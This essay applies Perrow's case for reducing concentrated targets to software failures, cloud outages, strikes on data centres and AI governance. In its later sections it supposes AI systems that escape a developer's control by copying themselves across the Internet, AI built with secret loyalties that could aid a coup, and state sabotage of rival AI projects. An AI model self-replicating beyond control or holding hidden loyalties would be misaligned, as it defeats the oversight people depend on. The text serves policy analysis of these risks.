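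Computers running other operating systems kept working, as Perrow would have predicted. But more than 99% of Windows machines did too, so Windows' market share is a poor guide to the damage. The disruption was severe because airlines, hospitals and banks had bought the same security software and received the same file within minutes of each other.

Roslyn Layton, a telecommunications consultant who writes for ProMarket, a site on competition policy, studied whether CrowdStrike's market position had made the failure worse. She concluded that concentration can create vulnerabilities but also protects customers well against everyday attacks. In her view, better testing and gradual updates could prevent a repeat without the risks of breaking up the market. She does not measure the extra protection, so it is hard to say how much of it customers would lose in a break-up.

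Her remedy is persuasive for this kind of accident. If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those machines and waited an hour, it would have crashed about 85,000 of them. A staged update is a form of target reduction, since it limits how many machines are exposed at one time, and a company can adopt it without changing its size. But customers who get the update last wait longer for protection against new attacks, and a fault that takes weeks to appear will pass through every stage.

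Releasing updates in stages also does nothing against an attacker who finds a flaw already present in every copy, because he can attack them all at once. Only using different software protects against that. Accidents may be more common than attacks, though. Perrow cites a Canadian survey that found 347 failures affecting critical infrastructure between 1994 and 2005, and most of those involving software were unintentional.

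### Why customers stay together

Customers often rely on the same supplier even when they have others to choose from. On 20 October 2025, a fault in one region of Amazon Web Services, which rents computing to other businesses, interrupted payment systems, hospitals and the British tax authority. Layton gives an estimate of $75 million per hour in business losses.

The region, in Northern Virginia, is the company's oldest and largest. Stratechery's *Resiliency and Scale* explains that it has the cheapest machines and gets new features first, and that programming tutorials use it as the default. Each new customer adds to the scale that attracts more customers. Data centres used to fail more often, but a failure usually affected only one business.

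A customer can pay for a second region or provider, but many small firms lack the staff to run both. Customers that could afford a backup may still decline it, because patients and taxpayers bear much of the loss. More competition would not change that decision unless customers had to pay for the harm or regulators required a backup for essential services.

### Who would pass the laws?

Perrow's proposals need a government strong enough to restructure whole industries, yet much of his book describes governments that failed to regulate them. Branscomb made this objection in his review, writing that if executives have other priorities and regulation stays weak, even smaller targets will remain "a mirage on the desert of political economy". He preferred building trust between government and industry, and expected global competition to give firms more reason to invest in resilience.

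Officials can learn a great deal from working with a company, but they are unlikely to persuade it to become smaller. Stockton noted that the federal security plan for information technology relied on Microsoft's help and contained no proposal to reduce the dominance of Windows.

Tierney doubted that the public would demand change. She saw "virtually no sustained political support" for reducing disaster losses. The American economy can absorb hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so disasters matter mainly to their victims, while developers and industry have a constant interest in weaker rules.

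Perrow's answer was campaign finance reform, because politicians rely on companies to pay for their television advertising. He pointed out that the 1992 act that opened the power lines to competition also let electricity companies donate to candidates again, which they had been unable to do since scandals in the 1930s. If full public financing proved impossible, he wanted at least serious limits on spending.

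This reform would not be enough. It responds to Branscomb by making strong regulation more likely, but the politicians who would have to pass it won their seats under the present rules. Perrow admitted that two decades of effort had achieved very little. The Supreme Court struck down compulsory limits on campaign spending in 1976 and limits on independent spending by corporations in 2010. Even a successful reform would leave much of Tierney's problem in place, because voters would still give little thought to rare disasters and towns would still want the property tax from new houses.

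Campaign reform is not always necessary either. In 2005, two years after the blackout, Congress made reliability standards for the grid compulsory, and utilities that neglect the trees near their power lines now risk fines of up to a million dollars a day. But the same law allowed large utilities to become larger by repealing a 1935 act that had restricted the growth of electricity holding companies.

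Perrow thought breaking up such corporations was probably "inconceivable", and he also proposed measures that would require less action by Congress. Courts could hold software companies liable for security failures, and insurers could charge careless firms more. The federal government, which by his figures bought about 42% of software and computing services, could insist on secure products. These measures are more realistic than a break-up, but they reduce the target only if they lead customers to use different systems or keep a working backup.

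## AI data centres and control of AI: where the argument fits and where it reverses

Writers on artificial intelligence cite Perrow fairly often, but usually for his 1984 theory of normal accidents. Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many AI systems may be more prone to such accidents than nuclear plants or aircraft, because nobody fully understands how they work and they act too fast for people to step in. *Viewpoint* (Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy) and *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) use the same theory. Maas comes closest to target reduction when he recommends variety among deployed AI systems, so that one error does not crash them all. Perrow's 2007 book makes the same argument for using several operating systems, but Maas does not cite it.

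An essay on the web forum LessWrong, *modularity and assembly ai safety via thinking smaller*, applies *The Next Catastrophe* to the design of AI models, not to data centres or companies. It proposes replacing large general models with small specialised modules, which engineers would assemble for a task and then take apart or reset, because an AI system that exists only briefly has little time to carry out a harmful plan. The essay cites an experiment in which researchers extracted the parts of an image classifier that recognised single categories, and these parts usually worked as well as the whole. This is weak evidence that the method would work on powerful models, because recognising one kind of picture is much easier to separate from a network than a skill like planning. The essay concedes that frequent retraining would be expensive and that combined modules may perform worse.

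*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) raises Perrow's questions using ideas from ecology and finance. It argues that societies survive shocks because their institutions fail for unrelated reasons. It compares relying on a few AI suppliers to relying on one crop, and cites an estimate that three companies had 88% of the market for business access to language models by late 2025.

### Data centres under attack

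AI also depends on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run it. Epoch AI, a research group, examined about 500 large AI computing systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Companies owned 80% of the capacity in its sample, up from 40% in 2019, and about three quarters of the capacity was in the United States. The largest system in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, with 200,000 AI chips and a power demand of about 300 megawatts. The leading systems' performance had been doubling every nine months. At that rate, the largest system at the end of 2026 would be about five times as powerful as Colossus was in March 2025.

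In March 2026, early in the Iran war, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain. The strikes damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water from the fire suppression systems did further harm, according to Connor Martin's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

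Amazon divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centres with their own power and network connections. A fire or power failure in one zone should leave the others running. Six months after the strikes, Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in one of its three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026) adds in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that damage to several zones had in effect taken the whole Bahrain region offline. Most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* points out that zones within one region offer limited protection when an attack destroys several facilities. The Fukushima reactors had the same weakness because they shared a shoreline.

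Ukraine attacked three of the six data centres of Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, that October. Drones set fire to the Sasovo site on the night of 7 October, damaged part of the Kaluga site on 9 October and shut down the Vladimir site that weekend (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). The Ukrainian government called the attacks a response to Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centres. Ukraine had not previously made data centres part of its air campaign (Benson, 2026, *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*).

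The effects went beyond Yandex's own email, taxis and payments. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reports problems with news sites, a St. Petersburg airport's online services and glucose monitors for people with diabetes. Some customers could not access their money, and people in Kyrgyzstan, Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food.

Yandex restored the key functions of all its services within three weeks, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026). By 10 November it had recovered 97.16% of the data that customers kept in its cloud. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) reports that the rest was lost because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. The loss may have come to 100,000 terabytes, but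 customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing.

Both attacks support Perrow's view that dispersal limits losses, but also show that data is much easier to disperse than machines. Unlike a tank of chlorine, records can be copied to another country, so a company can disperse them without building smaller data centres. Replacing hardware is slower. Experts told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that Yandex would need about six months to replace its damaged equipment. Its three supercomputers, which it uses partly to train AI, run on American chips that Russia cannot easily buy.

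Size adds to the problem. Martin notes that data centres have averaged about 100,000 square feet, while the original plan for the Stargate campus in the Emirates covered ten square miles, nearly 2,800 times as much. Officials there are reportedly reviewing that plan. The Tom's Hardware article *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the country is considering underground sites. By Perrow's standards, burying a data centre is like raising a levee, because it improves protection but leaves just as much to lose if the protection fails.

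### Training an AI model at several sites

Running a finished AI model at many sites is fairly easy, because each site can hold its own copy and answer different users. Training is harder to divide, because thousands of chips each process some of the data, and in ordinary training they must combine their corrections to the model before any can take the next step.

Suppose a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and the correction to each takes two bytes. Two sites would have to exchange two terabytes in each direction at every training step. Over a link that carries one terabit per second, this takes 16 seconds. If the calculation takes ten seconds, the chips would spend most of their time waiting. Companies can buy faster links, but they must also find land, power and cooling at every site.

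Sites can also communicate less often. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng, Rusu and colleagues (2023) had groups of chips train separately for many steps before combining their results. On fairly small language models, this worked as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication. In the example above, the sites would exchange data for 16 seconds about every 83 minutes.

Whether spreading out the sites makes training safer also depends on how they are connected. If four sites must work in step and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given month, there is a 3.9% chance that training is interrupted that month. This tight coupling makes four sites worse than one. Sites that combine results only occasionally are closer to Perrow's loosely connected modules, because the others can keep training when one drops out.

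A company can protect a finished model from destruction by keeping copies in several places. But each copy gives thieves another chance to steal the model, and they need only one, so a company worried about spies would want few copies.

### Large data centres are easier to police

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) argues that concentration has an advantage, because it helps governments regulate AI through its hardware, which is easier than regulating it through data or software. A large data centre is hard to hide, officials can count its chips, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. A government could require the owners of large clusters to report what they are training, or deny chips to a developer that ignores safety rules.

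Dispersing computing power would make AI harder to control, because a rule that covers only large clusters will miss a developer who trains across many small ones, just as a rule for large chlorine stores misses a row of small tanks. Governments could lower the threshold, but they would then have to monitor universities and ordinary businesses. Sastry and his co-authors warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy, and that the power to decide who gets compute could become too concentrated. They recommend leaving small users alone and putting legal limits on the regulators.

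A regulator can watch ten large data centres more easily than a thousand small ones, but the owners of ten very expensive data centres may have more influence over the regulator. Perrow would have recognised this danger, because he expected powerful companies to capture their regulators.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang go further in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) and rely on data centres being open to attack. They propose that states deter each other from seizing a decisive lead in AI by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. A threatened state could begin with spying and covert interference, then escalate to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing the data centres. Perrow wanted to leave an attacker less to destroy, but this strategy fails if there is too little to destroy or if a rival has spread its training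 over so many sites that nobody can stop it.

Perrow would have liked the proposal's measure of building AI data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. But people who live far from a data centre may also depend on it. Martin notes that two of the Yandex sites handled both AI work and everyday cloud services. A strike meant to stop AI training there could also cut off payments and medical devices. States that want to make this threat without hurting the public would have to keep AI training separate from ordinary services as well as away from towns.

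The 2026 attacks are only a partial test, since neither Iran nor Ukraine was trying to stop a rival from building a dangerous AI. They do show that drones can disable large data centres, and how quickly an owner can respond. Yandex had moved all three supercomputers to a new location by late October, which suggests that at least some of the hardware survived. A state that expected sabotage could move its computers in advance. Cyberattacks might still work against dispersed sites if they all ran the same software, so the strategy does not depend entirely on large buildings. But each side would have a strong reason to remove the weaknesses that the other's threat relies on.

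### When more developers mean more danger

Data centres are targets, but the AI inside them may also be a hazard. Perrow's argument can reverse here, because splitting up an industry does not always make the worst accident smaller. A developer might lose control of an AI system that copies itself across the Internet, or release one that helps someone make a contagious weapon. In either case, the damage would not depend on the developer's market share.

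Suppose each of *k* developers independently has the same chance *p* of starting such a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. The figures below use a *p* of 1% only as an illustration, since nobody knows the real number.

| Number of developers | Chance of a catastrophe in a year | Chance allowed for each developer to keep the total at 1% |
|---|---|---|
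| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.33% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.10% |
| 30 | 26.0% | 0.03% |

The nine small chlorine stores also made accidents more frequent, but each accident released a ninth as much gas. Replacing one AI developer with ten small ones doesn't reduce the harm per accident if any one of them can cause the full loss. This is the case where *a* is zero in the earlier formula for splitting a store, and expected harm grows almost in proportion to the number of parts. Each of the ten developers would have to be about ten times as safe as the single one to keep the expected harm the same.

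Perrow conceded something similar about epidemics but treated them as a rare exception. If the worst AI accidents would spread in the same way, that exception covers the cases that matter most.

Three things could weaken the calculation. The first is that many AI failures would not spread. A faulty model that gives bad medical advice harms the patients of the hospitals that use it, so ten suppliers with a tenth of the market each would limit the damage as effectively as nine small tanks do. Maas's advice about variety fits these cases well.

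Developers are also not fully independent, since they hire from the same pool of researchers and use similar methods. If all ten shared a fault, the total chance would fall back towards 1%, because they would mostly fail together or not at all. This result is odd after Perrow's chapters on software, because variety limits the damage from failures that affect only one supplier's customers but creates more chances for a failure that spreads everywhere to begin.

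The most important doubt is whether the loss stays the same. If ten developers have AI of similar strength and one releases a dangerous system, the other nine might be able to contain it by finding it and repairing the flaws it exploits. If a single dominant developer released one, no comparable system would exist to contain it. This defence works only if the other developers act quickly and their systems do not share the same fault. It would help much less against a biological weapon, because an epidemic can spread faster than good advice can stop it.

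AI may also weaken the protection that dispersal gives in the industries Perrow studied. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes an attack in which hackers switch many household thermostats on and off together until the power surges burn out transformers. It warns that AI could coordinate attacks on several targets at once. A hundred small utilities are good protection against a storm or a careless operator, but less so against an attacker who no longer needs a hundred skilled people to attack them all on the same day.

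### Who should control AI?

Concentrating AI also concentrates political power, which was the kind of concentration that worried Perrow most. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, ranks the centralisation of power among the most important AI risks, alongside weapons and cyberattacks. Having more developers may dilute power, but it may also give more people access to dangerous systems.

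Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth*, argue for dispersal much as Perrow does, though they do not mention him. They call the power and wealth of AI companies "the greatest existential risk facing society today". In Saline Township, Michigan, which has about 3,000 people, local officials voted against a data centre backed by OpenAI and Oracle. The developers sued, forced a settlement and went ahead. Schneier and Sanders want state regulation, a tax on AI computing, publicly controlled AI and, like Perrow, public financing of election campaigns.

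One of their examples complicates the argument. Political groups linked to Anthropic and OpenAI spent millions of dollars on opposite sides of a New York congressional primary, with Anthropic's side favouring stricter regulation. Schneier and Sanders dismiss the dispute over safety as mostly marketing. They may be right about the companies' motives, but a company can profit from describing a real danger. The example also suggests that competition does not keep companies' money out of politics, so creating more companies might not either.

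A more specific fear is that AI could help a small group overthrow a government. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought set this out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. AI systems that do the same work might obey one leader, or have secret loyalties built into them. The danger is greatest if a few people have sole access to the most capable systems. The researchers therefore want several independent bodies to have access to these capabilities, and outside auditors to check for hidden loyalties.

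The case for few developers starts from the calculation above and adds that competition may make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models teams that race to build the first powerful AI and can go faster by skimping on safety. In the model, adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks helps a team more than skill does. If competition raised each developer's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of ten developers would cause one would be about 18%. A single project would also have fewer copies of its model to protect from theft.

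Supporters of dispersal can reply that a single project might be careless because it had no rivals, and that outsiders would find it hard to check. If the single project had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, ten developers at 0.4% each would be slightly safer, with a total of 3.9%. Nobody has measured these chances, so we can't tell from this calculation which arrangement is better, but it shows that each of the ten developers would need to have about a tenth of the single project's risk just to match it.

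Supporters of a single project can answer the fear of a coup by proposing to divide control within it. Sastry and his co-authors discuss requiring several parties to approve a risky use of compute, much as some nuclear weapons require more than one person to authorise them. If three parties each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous project, the chance that it goes ahead is 0.1% when all three must agree, but about 27% when any one of them can proceed alone, as separate developers can.

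This would spread power without multiplying the places where a catastrophe could start, but any one party could also block a useful project. The 0.1% figure holds only while the three judge independently. If one president can appoint or dismiss all of them, they could all fail for the same reason, and the real chance could be close to 10%. Perrow's account of FEMA's decline is a good reason to worry about this.
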